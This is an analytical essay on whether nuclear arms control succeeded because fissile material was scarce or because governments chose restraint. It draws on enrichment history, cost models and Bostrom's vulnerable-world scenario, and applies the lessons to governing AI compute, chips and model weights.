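# Material bottlenecks and political will as explanations of arms control success

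## Arms control, its success, and two ways to explain it

Arms control means agreed or imposed limits on developing, holding, spreading or using a weapon. States usually write these limits into treaties. Victors have also imposed them on defeated states, as the Allies did on Germany at Versailles in 1919, and exporting countries have imposed them by refusing to sell. The record is uneven. Nearly every government that could pay for rifles, tanks and combat aircraft has acquired them, while only nine states have nuclear weapons eighty-one years after the first test.

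Two explanations of these successes recur in the literature. One attributes a weapon's rarity to a material bottleneck, a necessary input that few actors can make or buy and that has no ready substitute. The other credits political will, meaning a readiness to make sacrifices for restraint by forgoing the weapon, refusing to supply others or punishing violators. Which explanation is correct matters once the means of making the weapon spread. A treaty can then do little if scarcity kept the weapon rare, but if restraint did, the weapon can stay rare for a long time. Proposals to limit advanced AI draw on both ideas, some relying on the scarcity of specialised chips and others on agreement among governments and companies.

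### Forms of control and tests of success

Nonproliferation is the part of arms control that aims to keep a weapon from new holders. For nuclear weapons, the main agreement is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. Carl Robichaud, a nuclear security specialist, summarises its terms in a 2023 essay for Asterisk. States that had already tested a bomb agreed not to share weapons technology, the other signatories agreed not to acquire weapons, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian facilities. A cap lets the parties keep a weapon but limits how many or which kinds they hold. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 eliminated American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, but both countries kept other nuclear weapons. A ban forbids possession, use or both. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of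 poison gas in war but not its stockpiling. The Treaty of Tlatelolco of 1967, which all 33 countries of Latin America and the Caribbean eventually signed, bans making, testing or possessing nuclear weapons.

Governments enter arms control agreements for different reasons, which makes it harder to judge whether an agreement succeeded. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) distinguishes disarmament, which aims to shrink arsenals and the institutions behind them, from stability, which aims to limit weapons that reward striking first, and from advantage, which aims to keep a rival's forces below one's own. The United States and Britain sought advantage between the world wars when they limited Japan to 60% of the naval strength each allowed itself. Such an agreement can satisfy one signatory and embitter another. It is safer to judge success by three tests of what happened to the weapon: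 whether few actors hold it, whether the parties kept to the limits they accepted, and whether it went unused in war.

Few states have nuclear weapons, and none has used one in war since August 1945. The record on limits is much worse. Robichaud notes that the United States and the Soviet Union were still aiming 57,000 warheads at each other when the Cold War ended. The total has since fallen a long way, and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) estimates 12,187 warheads in January 2026. But New START, the treaty that capped American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor, and Kristensen and Korda's *World nuclear forces* (2026) finds about 130 more warheads in usable military stockpiles than a year earlier. The NPT is also a limit, and most of its 191 signatories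 have kept to it, although Iraq, Libya and North Korea all ran secret programmes. Whether limits on nuclear weapons have succeeded therefore depends on which limit one has in mind. Arms control did worse with interwar warships. The naval treaties capped fleets for some years, but Germany and Japan cheated on their arms control commitments, and the ships were eventually used in war.

The two explanations apply unevenly to the three tests. A material bottleneck can explain why few states hold nuclear weapons and why a new arsenal stays small. North Korea, for example, has perhaps 60 assembled warheads and enough material for at least 30 more, according to SIPRI. A bottleneck cannot easily explain why a state with thousands of warheads has not fired one in war since 1945, or why two such states agreed to scrap a class of missile they knew how to build. The dispute is therefore greatest over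 the number of holders, where both explanations fit the basic facts.

### Nine states where many expected twenty-five

There are fewer nuclear powers than most forecasters expected. The best-known warning came from Kennedy (1963), in *The President's News Conference* of 21 March, when a reporter asked whether he still hoped for a ban on nuclear tests. Kennedy replied that he was haunted by the feeling that by 1970, "unless we are successful", there might be 10 nuclear powers instead of 4, and by 1975, 15 or 20. He could imagine a president in the 1970s facing a world with 15, 20 or 25 nuclear-armed nations.

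Retellings of Kennedy's warning often omit two details. His figures were totals that included the four existing nuclear states, although *Predicting Proliferation* (Yusuf 2009), a survey of six decades of forecasts, treats them as counts of new ones. He was also arguing for a treaty, so the numbers described what might happen if diplomacy failed. The warning is therefore weak evidence against him as a forecaster, and it does not support the view that diplomacy was irrelevant. His earlier forecast carried no such condition. He cited indications that 10, 15 or 20 nations would have a nuclear capacity by the end of 1964, in remarks reprinted in the Carnegie Endowment's *JFK on Nuclear Weapons and Non-Proliferation* (2003). By the end of that year, five had tested a bomb. By 1975 the total was seven, including Israel, which had not declared its weapon, and India, which described the device it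 exploded in 1974 as peaceful.

The press conference drew on a secret memorandum that Kennedy's defense secretary, Robert McNamara, had written a month before. McNamara named eight countries that might acquire nuclear weapons within a decade (China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel) and expected more to follow as production costs fell by a factor of two to five. Four of the eight built the bomb, though South Africa later dismantled its arsenal. The CIA's *Likelihood and Consequences of a Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons Systems* (June 1963), a National Intelligence Estimate, also listed eight countries with the physical and financial means, but with Canada and Italy in place of Australia and South Africa. It estimated that Canada could test a weapon one to two years after deciding to build one, and Italy and Japan after five to six years, but judged that only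 China had started.

Forecasters outside government were more pessimistic. The National Planning Association, an American research group, concluded in 1960 that twelve countries could each produce a few plutonium weapons within five years. The British politician Denis Healey wrote that year that no country had yet "resisted the temptation" to build nuclear weapons once it was physically able to. Leonard Beaton, a British analyst who had been fairly hopeful in 1962, projected in 1966 that there might be 32 nuclear states by 1995. After India's test, the CIA identified ten more countries with both the potential and the incentive to build nuclear weapons. According to Robichaud, only three states have acquired them since then: Pakistan, North Korea and, for a time, South Africa.

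Yusuf finds that an overwhelming majority of the classified and academic studies from 1949 to 1964 considered the spread of nuclear weapons to more states inevitable. He blames this partly on a habit of treating technology as the driving force and neglecting intent. The documents only partly support him. The intelligence estimate of June 1963 did consider intent, judging that "national differences in political determination and strategic objectives" would probably matter more than wealth or technical skill. In 1965 the US government's Committee on Nuclear Proliferation advised that a major American effort had promise of "halting or retarding" the spread. Some officials, then, already had the political explanation but lacked confidence that enough governments would choose restraint.

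The puzzle may also be partly an illusion. *The Oracles of Proliferation* (Pelopidas, 2011) traces the pessimism to the word "proliferation", which strategists borrowed from biology around 1960 and which suggests cells multiplying on their own. On its count, even the most pessimistic studies find only 39 states that ever engaged in nuclear activities of military concern, about a fifth of the members of the United Nations. Ten of them crossed the nuclear threshold and 28 gave up. The number of states with nuclear weapons on their soil also fell, from ten in 1991, including Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, which had inherited Soviet warheads, to six five years later (the count leaves out India, which had tested a device but not declared an arsenal). If most governments never wanted the bomb, their abstention needs no special explanation. This correction is fair and narrows the question a good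 deal, but the two explanations still disagree about why the 28 governments that took some steps towards a weapon then stopped.

### Fissile material, chips and weights

A nuclear explosion needs fissile material, whose atoms split when neutrons strike them and release more neutrons, so that the splitting multiplies in a tiny fraction of a second. In practice this material is either highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the form that sustains such a reaction. A plant must raise that share to 20 per cent for the uranium to count as highly enriched, and to around 90 per cent for a typical weapon. Plants now usually do this with gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at great speed to separate the lighter atoms from the heavier. Plutonium, which hardly exists in nature, forms inside a reactor when uranium fuel absorbs neutrons,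 and a chemical plant must then extract it from the intensely radioactive spent fuel. Both routes overlap with civilian nuclear power, and the intelligence estimate of 1963 already described the early stages of the plutonium route as scarcely distinguishable from a peaceful programme.

The corresponding inputs in AI need more explanation. A modern AI model is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions or even trillions of numbers called weights. Developers find these numbers by training. The model makes a prediction, such as the next word in a passage, and a program measures the error and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce it. This cycle repeats over an enormous body of data. Training therefore consists of a huge amount of simple arithmetic, which engineers count in floating-point operations (FLOP), and the total is called compute. AI chips are processors built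 to do many of these operations at once, and the developers of leading models link tens of thousands of them in data centres. Running the trained model to answer a question or carry out a task is called inference. A single answer takes a tiny fraction of the compute used in training, but serving millions of users takes a great many chips. The weights are stored in a file, which together with some code is the model. Anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run it. Some developers publish the file for anyone to download, and these models are called open-weight models.

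Robichaud thinks computing power is the most likely AI counterpart to enriched uranium and plutonium, because training requires large clusters of servers that outsiders can locate and observe. He adds that it is hard to tell whether a cluster is being used for good or harm. The comparison is also weak because every warhead needs its own fissile material, whereas one training run produces weights that anyone with the file can copy with almost no effort. The compute required for a given capability also keeps falling as researchers find ways to train equally capable models with less.

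### A cost model of acquisition

The idea that governments weigh the bomb as they would another costly undertaking is nearly as old as the forecasts. Rostow (1964), in *A Way of Thinking About Nuclear Proliferation*, a US government memorandum, called the decision to build a "complex politico-military calculus" and urged Washington to work on the specific factors that entered into it in each capital. A bare version of that calculus takes one line. A state acquires a weapon if

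B > M + P

where B is the benefit it expects, M the material cost and P the political cost. M covers money, time, skilled people and the trouble of getting hold of the necessary inputs. P covers sanctions, lost allies, the risk of a preventive attack, opposition at home and a leader's own aversion to the weapon.

The 1963 estimate shows roughly how large American analysts thought M was. A minimal programme, producing one or two low-yield weapons a year, would cost $140–180 million up to the first detonation and $20–30 million a year after that. A programme producing 15 to 30 weapons a year would cost $600–700 million before its first test. These figures were for countries with a solid industrial base. A country without one could not build the bomb unless it had a great deal of foreign help. In the model, this means that without such help its M was too high for any benefit to match.

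Suppose ten states expect benefits of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10 from a weapon. In one world the weapon is hard to make and nobody punishes those who make it, so M = 6 and P = 0. The four states with benefits of 7 to 10 acquire it. In another world the weapon is fairly easy to make but the political penalty for making it is heavy, so M = 2 and P = 4. The sum is again 6, and the same four states acquire it. Until conditions change, an observer who knows which states hold the weapon cannot tell the two worlds apart.

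| | Hard to make (M = 6, P = 0) | Politically costly (M = 2, P = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Holders at the start | 4 | 4 |
| Holders if political costs vanish | 4 | 8 |
| Holders if material costs halve | 7 | 5 |

History seldom supplies such clean changes, so the practical test is whether the states that abstained could have built the weapon. Where the weapon is hard to make, the six states without it could not build it at any price they would think worth paying. Where it is politically costly, all six could meet the material cost without strain. A long list of states that could have built the weapon but did not would therefore count heavily against a pure bottleneck, but it would not prove political will. In the second world, the states with benefits of 1 and 2 would stay out even without any penalties, because the weapon is worth no more to them than the cost of making it. They give up nothing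 by abstaining, and political will, as defined above, involves bearing a cost. Pelopidas's objection applies here. To credit restraint, one has to show that an abstainer could have built the weapon and had some real interest in doing so.

The model's simplifications affect how the evidence should be read. It gives every state the same M and P, though these differ greatly between a rich ally of the United States and a poor, isolated dictatorship. It must also account for alliances. *Toward a More Proliferated World* (2020), from the Washington think tank CNAS, lists American security commitments alongside treaties and penalties as barriers to acquiring nuclear weapons. But a promise of protection mainly lowers B, since an ally protected by another state's nuclear weapons has less need of its own. Such a promise still belongs under political will, because the protector accepts a cost and a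 risk in making it.

A harder problem is that M is itself partly political, because the suppliers of reactors, centrifuge parts and know-how decide whom to serve. After India's test, the main nuclear exporters drew up a "trigger list" of goods that they would sell only under IAEA safeguards, and they formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Such measures, called supply-side controls, deny inputs or knowledge to would-be builders. In the example, suppose the weapon's natural material cost is 2, suppliers add 4 by refusing to sell, and there is no punishment. Four states acquire the weapon, and the six that abstain cannot get the parts. Judged by ability alone, this looks like the world in which the weapon is intrinsically hard to make. Yet if the suppliers agreed to sell, eight states would build it. Explaining any case therefore requires establishing why the input was scarce, as well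 as whether it was.

Much of the scholarly debate has divided along a similar line. Hymans (2006) describes a "realist" camp, which holds that nuclear weapons are so valuable that only strong supply-side controls can hold back their spread, and an "idealist" camp, which asks why states want the bomb in the first place. He considers realist intuitions a very poor guide to what happened, but warns that the idealist approach also has pitfalls. Sagan (2010) argues that separating supply from demand has drawn attention away from how the two interact: political choices shape a country's technical development, and reaching a technical threshold can change the politics of the next decision. The strength of that second effect remains unsettled, and Sagan's *The Causes of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2011) concedes that researchers still lack robust knowledge of how civilian nuclear power programmes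 relate to the acquisition of weapons.

The two explanations can therefore combine as well as compete, most plainly in supplier controls. Refusing to sell works only when there are few suppliers. If twenty countries exported centrifuge parts, a buyer refused by one would go to another, and a buyer able to make the parts at home would hardly be affected. But scarcity does not restrain anyone when the suppliers are eager to share. From the 1950s the United States supplied civilian nuclear facilities abroad through its Atoms for Peace programme to gain influence. By 1963, according to the intelligence estimate, more than a hundred reactors, most of them small research models, were running or under construction in states without the bomb.

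## What makes a material or technology a bottleneck

Whether refusing to sell an input can keep a weapon rare depends on six conditions, each of which an analyst can check.

### Six conditions

A material bottleneck is an input that has no ready substitute, that few actors produce, and whose role must be filled for the weapon to work. For governments to use the bottleneck for control, holders must be able to withhold the input, inspectors must be able to count it, and copying it must be expensive.

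Whether a material counts as a bottleneck depends on how broadly it is defined. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), an American plan for the international control of atomic energy, held that chain reactions are impossible without uranium. Thorium can also yield explosive material, but only with a fairly substantial amount of uranium to start the process. The UN Atomic Energy Commission's *First Report of the Atomic Energy Commission to the Security Council* (1946) likewise described uranium and thorium as the only known raw materials for nuclear fuel. Uranium ore is therefore strictly necessary for nuclear weapons, but highly enriched uranium is not, since plutonium can replace it. In *On the Regulation of Dual-Use Nuclear Technology* (2016), the nuclear policy specialist James Acton adds another alternative, uranium-233, which the United States has used in test warheads. It makes more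 sense to apply the conditions for a bottleneck to fissile material as a whole, since every kind is hard to make.

The number of producers also changes from one stage to the next. According to Acton, about 110 states could make some of the non-nuclear components that nuclear facilities use, but only 14 operated enrichment plants and 10 operated plants that separate plutonium.

Fissile material is unusually easy to count. Acton explains that, except inside a reactor, the mass of each uranium isotope stays the same, so what enters a plant must equal what leaves it plus what remains. Suppose an enrichment plant takes in 10,000 kg of natural uranium, which contains 70 kg of uranium-235. It declares 1,000 kg of reactor fuel enriched to 4 per cent (40 kg of uranium-235) and 9,000 kg of waste at 0.3 per cent (27 kg), which leaves 3 kg of uranium-235 unaccounted for. The IAEA treats 25 kg of uranium-235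 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for a bomb, though some experts think a beginner could manage with less. Because measurements have errors and inspectors can check only samples, the method gives them statistical confidence rather than certainty.

### Four sources of difficulty

An input can be hard to get because it is rare in nature, because it is hard to make, because the work takes skill that documents do not convey, or because those who have the input refuse to sell it.

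The Acheson-Lilienthal report of 1946 noted that rich uranium and thorium ores occur in relatively few places compared with oil, so natural scarcity looked promising as a basis for control. But the report also proposed that an international agency continuously survey for new deposits and look for ways to recover the metals from poorer sources, which suggests that its drafters did not expect the scarcity to last. Prospectors have since found uranium on every inhabited continent.

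Bottlenecks that come from difficult manufacturing have lasted longer. Acton estimates that developing the technology to enrich uranium on a meaningful scale costs at least a few hundred million dollars, even for a state that starts with stolen designs and parts.

Tacit knowledge is harder to measure. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes the sociologists Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie, who define it as knowledge that nobody has made explicit, and perhaps nobody can, so documents and computer files cannot fully transfer it. Designing a bomb on paper seems to need rather little of it. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* recounts how three young physicists with no weapons experience produced a credible design from unclassified sources at the request of the Livermore laboratory in California.

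*Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (2013), by the historian Michael Dennis, collects cases of people who had the documents and still struggled to build a working device. Livermore's first two nuclear tests in the 1950s failed, although its designers had full access to the explicit knowledge of Los Alamos, the older weapons laboratory. But they were also trying new materials and designs, which partly explains the failures. The Soviet Union had plans from the spy Klaus Fuchs and still needed four years, but it had to build a whole nuclear industry in that time. Pakistan is a better test because it reportedly received both a bomb blueprint and enough highly enriched uranium for two weapons from China in 1982. Dennis judges that this hardly sped up its programme. If the news reports he relies on are right, a lack of skill held Pakistan back even though it had the material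 and a design.

Refusal to sell differs from these three because a government can end it with a decision. Its effect still depends on them. In the cost model of the previous section, a state facing willing suppliers can either buy what it needs or make it, so its material cost M is the lower of the two:

M = min(cost of buying, cost of making)

In the earlier example, buying costs 2 and making costs 6, so the suppliers' refusal to sell raised M from 2 to 6. If new methods or stolen designs cut the cost of making to 3, the same refusal would raise M by only 1, and seven of the ten states would acquire the weapon instead of four.

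### Compute and the comparison with uranium

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case for treating compute as a bottleneck. It claims that compute has four properties. Compute is detectable because the chips for large-scale training fill buildings that may cover several football fields. The paper cites a cluster of 20,000 chips that would draw more than 25 megawatts before cooling. Compute is excludable because whoever has the chips can cut off everyone else's access, and because a chip busy with one user's work cannot do another's at the same time. It is quantifiable because anyone with access can count the chips and measure their speed, memory and connections. Its supply is concentrated because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. TSMC in turn depends on extreme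 ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them.

Data and algorithms are much weaker bottlenecks by these criteria. Once someone publishes an algorithm, others can copy it for almost nothing. Sastry and colleagues recall that the US government failed to restrict RSA encryption in the 1970s.

None of the four properties shows that compute is necessary. Sastry and colleagues base that claim on the record of leading models, whose training compute had doubled about every six months since 2010. They concede that some specialised models need far less. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, used about a hundredth as much compute as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. If a model trained with that little compute could do serious harm, controls on large clusters would miss it. A developer might also avoid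 detection by hiding a data centre underground, and a satellite image of a known data centre does not reveal what its chips are computing.

They compare mining and enriching uranium to making chips and training AI models. Both are long, expensive processes that outsiders could monitor, and both lead to products with peaceful and harmful uses. Chips look easier to control in one respect, because some steps in chipmaking have only one manufacturer, while each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group covers has between 6 and 59.

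Sastry and colleagues identify several ways the comparison between chips and nuclear material fails. Chips don't emit the radiation that border guards and inspectors rely on to find and identify nuclear material. A highly capable model has a wider range of uses than enriched uranium. Knowing how to design a bomb has often not been enough to make one, whereas published model weights let a person with moderate expertise skip training a model. Sastry and colleagues also note that a chip is more like a centrifuge than like uranium, because it does the processing.

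That last difference matters more than they allow, because it means the accounting method that works so well for uranium doesn't work for chips. Counting chips gives only an upper limit on how much computing their owner can do in a given time. A thousand chips running for ten months can do as much work as ten thousand running for one. An undeclared training run uses chip time but leaves every chip in place, so an inspector who counts only hardware will find nothing missing.

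*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that draw on nuclear history, argues that the differences between AI and nuclear technology can be useful too, because finding out that a nuclear policy would not work for AI is itself a lesson. The accounting problem is a good example. Hatz is replying to critics, who often reject nuclear comparisons altogether because AI is a general-purpose technology.

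### Barriers, delays and lifetimes

An absolute barrier is one that no amount of time or money will overcome. The need for uranium is such a barrier, because it follows from physics. Most other obstacles to building a weapon only delay it. Dennis concludes that a programme without tacit knowledge will probably fail more often in its early stages, cost more and take longer, but will not stop. He thinks the delay is valuable because it gives analysts and policymakers time to think and act.

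The delays that bottlenecks cause tend to shrink over time. An American enrichment company gave up on enriching uranium with lasers in 1999, after 27 years of national effort and more than $2 billion. Thirteen years later, as Acton recounts, US regulators licensed a commercial plant based on an Australian laser process, which the applicant had promoted as needing less space and energy than centrifuges. Such savings could also make a secret plant harder to find. Equipment also gradually replaces skill. Dennis gives the example of the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA. At first, only one technician in each laboratory, the one with "golden hands", could make it work, but laboratories now buy a machine for it. Occasionally a delay grows. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that if design work ceased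 and no new generation learned the craft, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense become uninvented.

For compute, a rough formula shows how long a bottleneck might last. Let R be what it costs today to train a model with some dangerous capability, A the amount an actor can spend, and h the number of years in which the cost halves. The actor has to wait T years, where

T = h × log₂(R / A)

Suppose the actor has one sixty-fourth of the money a training run costs. Sastry and colleagues estimate that computing per dollar has historically doubled every two years, and at that rate the actor could afford the run in 12 years. If researchers also halved the required compute each year, an assumption made only for illustration, the cost would halve every eight months and the wait would fall to four years. Making the run ten times as expensive would then delay the actor by only about 27 more months.

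This is why Sastry and colleagues suggest that controls on compute may determine when a capability spreads but not whether it does. That applies to a fixed capability, though. As long as the best models keep using more compute than their predecessors, a few developers can stay ahead while older capabilities become cheap. A bottleneck may therefore preserve a developer's lead for longer than it can keep any particular dangerous capability from spreading.

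### Seven inputs compared

The scores below are judgements, and each applies to the purpose in brackets. "Partly" means the condition holds only for a time or to a degree. Precursor chemicals are the ingredients of a chemical agent, and pathogen cultures are living samples of microbes that cause disease.

| Input (purpose) | Necessary | No ready substitute | Few producers | Holders can withhold it | Inspectors can count it | Costly to copy |
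|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium ore (nuclear weapon) | Yes | Yes: thorium needs uranium | No: widespread deposits | Partly: many sellers | Yes: by mass | Yes |
| Highly enriched uranium (nuclear weapon) | Yes | Partly: plutonium | Yes: few states enrich | Yes | Yes: by mass | Yes |
| Precursor chemicals (chemical weapon) | Yes | Partly: alternatives exist | No: ordinary industry | Partly: large civilian trade | Partly: large civilian trade | Yes: each batch uses materials |
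| Pathogen cultures (biological weapon) | Yes | Partly: many agents | No: laboratories and nature | Partly: natural sources | No: they grow | No: they reproduce |
| EUV lithography machines (advanced chips) | Yes | Partly: other methods, less efficient | Yes: one company | Yes | Yes | Yes: decades of development |
| AI chips (training a leading model) | Yes | Partly: more chips of lower grade | Yes | Partly: smuggling and rental | Yes, but not their use | Yes |
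| Model weights (running a capable model) | Yes | Partly: rival models | Yes, at the frontier | Partly: only until release | No: copies are invisible | No: a file |

Failing one condition can cancel the benefit of meeting several others, so adding up the columns would be a mistake. Uranium ore is an essential input, but too many countries have it for one seller's refusal to matter much. Lithography machines and highly enriched uranium come closest to meeting all six conditions. Someone can take a copy of a pathogen culture or a model's weights and leave the original, so a complete inventory does not prove that nothing has leaked.

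The ranking agrees with an older one from a 2006 study by the US National Academy of Sciences, which Elisa Harris describes in *Concluding Observations*. The study ranked weapons by how far nonproliferation efforts could limit their spread. Nuclear weapons were the easiest to limit, cyber weapons were the hardest, and biological weapons were in between. Model weights are software, so they belong near cyber weapons in this ranking.

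### Bombs from glass, metal and a battery

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a world without the nuclear bottleneck. In this world, the physicist Leo Szilard, who conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, finds that anyone can set off a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Bostrom argues that secrecy would fail because other scientists would make the same discovery. Governments might ban physics research or confiscate glass, but they could hardly do without metal, and shards of glass would lie about for years. Bostrom expects many cities to be destroyed even in the optimistic version.

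In the cost model, M has fallen almost to zero, so anyone could build the bomb. How many people would build or use one depends on their motives and the chance of being stopped. Bostrom explicitly assumes limited policing, weak global governance, and an "apocalyptic residual" of people who would act to destroy civilisation even if they would suffer greatly for it. He writes that the disaster "almost follows from the law of large numbers" if each randomly chosen person has a small but appreciable chance of wanting to cause it.

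That argument depends mostly on the word "appreciable". If N people can build the bomb and each would use it with probability p, the expected number of attackers is N × p. With eight billion people and a p of one in ten million, the expected number is 800, enough to destroy hundreds of cities. If p is one in ten billion, it is below one. We cannot infer p from how easy the bomb is to make. Bostrom points out that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and Al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons, which makes a p of zero implausible but does not show how large p is. His milder case, in which five semi-skilled people need a year to make one small bomb, is less alarming partly because it takes five willing people instead of one. He thinks most cities would probably survive in that case.

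Bostrom also expects political will to change, and thinks that after a few explosions governments could be willing to impose mass confiscation, constant surveillance and execution on the spot. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, doubts that the real world is drifting towards such a scenario, and says he has yet to see a data series showing that small groups can do more damage than they once could. His doubt about the trend does not undermine the thought experiment.

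The argument is much stronger for individuals than for governments. Among billions of people, a tiny fraction would be enough to cause a catastrophe, and threats do not deter those who are willing to die. There are fewer than two hundred states, most have a great deal to lose, and Pelopidas found that most never took a step towards a weapon. Cheap bombs would presumably have tempted more of them, but how many more depends on what each government wanted and feared. Bostrom himself gives treaties and anti-proliferation efforts part of the credit for how few states took that step.

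## Fissile material and the rarity of nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons require fissile material, whereas the bomb Bostrom imagined needed only glass, metal and a battery. According to the bottleneck explanation, nuclear weapons are rare because this material is difficult to make. The evidence offered is that few states can make it and few have nuclear weapons.

Nobody disputes that nuclear weapons require fissile material or that nine states have them. Wood, Glaser and Kemp (2008), in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*, call making the material the most difficult step in building a weapon. The claim that few states *can* make it is less certain, because the usual evidence, such as Acton's count of enrichment and separation plants, shows only how few states *do*. A country may lack such a plant because foreign reactor fuel is cheaper, or because its government has promised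 not to build one. Explaining the rarity of nuclear weapons by the difficulty of making fissile material also assumes that states without the material would have built bombs if they could have made it. Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and Brazil all enrich uranium and have no nuclear weapons, so the ability to enrich does not always lead a state to build them.

### Early plants and foreign help

The bottleneck explanation fits the first years of the nuclear age best. During the Second World War the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, built a plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, that enriched uranium by gaseous diffusion, the method that came before the centrifuge. According to R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT quoted in Milan's *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025), the plant employed some 12,000 people at its wartime peak, enclosed 44 acres under one roof and by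 1945 used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. Oelrich and Barzashka, in *Centrifuges and Nuclear Weapon Proliferation*, also describe past enrichment as an extraordinary technical and industrial challenge. Kemp writes in a chapter of Sokolski's *Moving Beyond Pretense* (2014), a collection on nuclear power and proliferation, that only countries with large nuclear programmes mastered diffusion.

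Plutonium was easier to get in those years. A basic reactor was comparatively simple to build, and a government could buy a large research reactor abroad and call it peaceful. The first four nuclear states used plutonium in nearly all their weapons. Advocates of nonproliferation then tried to make it harder to get. They promoted light-water reactors, which are poorly suited to producing weapons-grade plutonium, and in the 1970s the United States stopped separating plutonium from spent fuel to show that civilian power could do without it. Plutonium is therefore hard to get partly because of policy. Promoting light-water reactors also had a side effect, which Kemp stresses. These reactors run on enriched uranium, and when the United States briefly stopped taking orders for it in 1973, its customers had a new reason to enrich their own.

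If making the material is the main obstacle, states that get help with it should acquire nuclear weapons more often. In *Importing the Bomb* (2009), the political scientist Matthew Kroenig tested this with data on "sensitive" transfers, meaning help with enrichment, plutonium separation or weapon design. He found that states better able to produce nuclear weapons, whether through such help or their own capacity, were more likely to acquire them. *Exporting the Bomb* (Kroenig 2010) gives the example of France, which provided sensitive assistance to Israel from 1959 to 1965. Most analysts believe that Israel had built its first weapon by 1967.

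In *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy* (2008), Matthew Fuhrmann argues that even ordinary civilian cooperation gives a country a nuclear bureaucracy and trained scientists, which make its government more willing to start a weapons programme. In a statistical analysis, he found that recipients were more likely both to start a programme and to acquire a bomb. If he is right, the cost model needs amending, because the assistance that lowers the material cost M also creates a group with an interest in the weapon, which may raise the benefit B that a government sees in it.

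Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, disputes the link between energy programmes and proliferation. He accepts that an energy programme improves a state's technical capacity, but argues that it also makes a secret weapons effort easier to detect and gives the state more to lose from sanctions, since its reactors depend on foreign supplies. He concludes that these political effects largely cancel the technical one.

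The findings on assistance also have a problem of cause and effect, because exporters choose whom to help and a government that already wants a bomb will look harder for a supplier. Israel had strong reasons to want nuclear weapons before France began helping it. Its case shows that foreign help can get a determined and capable state to a bomb sooner, but not that help would have the same effect on a state picked at random.

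### Kemp's history of the centrifuge

Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, disputes the claim that few states can make fissile material. He argues that nearly all states could now build basic gas centrifuges, of a type dating from around 1960, without foreign assistance or any goods that exporters could effectively deny them.

The Manhattan Project at first favoured centrifuges for enriching uranium, and in 1941 it allotted them nearly four times as much money as gaseous diffusion. It gave all the work to a single laboratory under the physicist Jesse Beams, whose machines never ran reliably, and it dropped the method in 1944. *Zippe's Centrifuges* (Wellerstein, 2012), a historian's review of an earlier article by Kemp, describes how German and Austrian prisoners in the Soviet Union later fixed the mechanical problems. The prisoners, who included the physicist Gernot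 Zippe, did this in the early 1950s with engineering ideas that mostly dated from around 1900. Kemp concludes that the centrifuge had been feasible during the war and that Beams's team had simply not found a good design. Wellerstein considers this a bold conclusion. If Kemp is right, the huge effort at Oak Ridge reflected what engineers happened to know in 1943, and enriching uranium did not inherently require work on that scale.

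Zippe left the Soviet Union in 1956 and repeated his work at the University of Virginia, and the US government published his reports between 1958 and 1960. American officials had already been trying to keep centrifuges scarce. Declassified papers show that in 1954 Washington stopped a company in occupied Germany from selling centrifuges to Brazil (National Security Archive, 2015), though Brazil obtained some later in the decade. In 1960 the United States persuaded the other Western programmes to classify their designs. By then the reports had spread around the world, and within a decade nine countries had successful programmes.

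Kemp's main figures come from a comparison of these programmes, which covers 20 countries in his article and his chapter in the Sokolski volume. In an interview for MIT News' *3 Questions*, he mentions 21 programmes. Of the 20 countries that acquired centrifuges, 17 began with small, simple machines, and 14 of those 17 developed the machines without foreign assistance to a standard suitable for making weapons. Programmes working alone needed 25 months on average to develop a machine ready for mass production, with a spread of 11 months either way. The American and British teams of 1960 had no more than 15 technical staff each, began with almost no relevant knowledge, and took about 15 months. The slowest programme, in Australia, took almost six years but never had more than six people.

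Enrichment plants became smaller, as did the teams. According to the passage Milan quotes, a plant able to enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year would fit in a high-school cafeteria and run on a single diesel generator. In 2014 it might have cost as little as $20 million.

These findings are narrower than they may seem. The 25 months cover developing a centrifuge, but not building a plant or a weapon. Kemp allows about another year, and 15 to 30 workers, to manufacture enough machines for a small plant. "Without foreign assistance" means without foreign engineers or stolen drawings, but almost all the programmes that began after 1960 still started from Zippe's published reports. The record therefore shows how fast engineers can copy a known design rather than invent one, though this hardly matters for a state starting today, which can read the same reports.

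The $20 million figure is hard to reconcile with Acton's estimate of at least a few hundred million dollars. The gap may be partly due to scope. Kemp prices a very small plant with the simplest machines, and he bases the centrifuge cost on what one German firm charged for a small batch around 1959. He also notes that buildings, piping and control systems might cost more than the machines. The claim that enrichment has become cheap for a state is safer than any particular sum.

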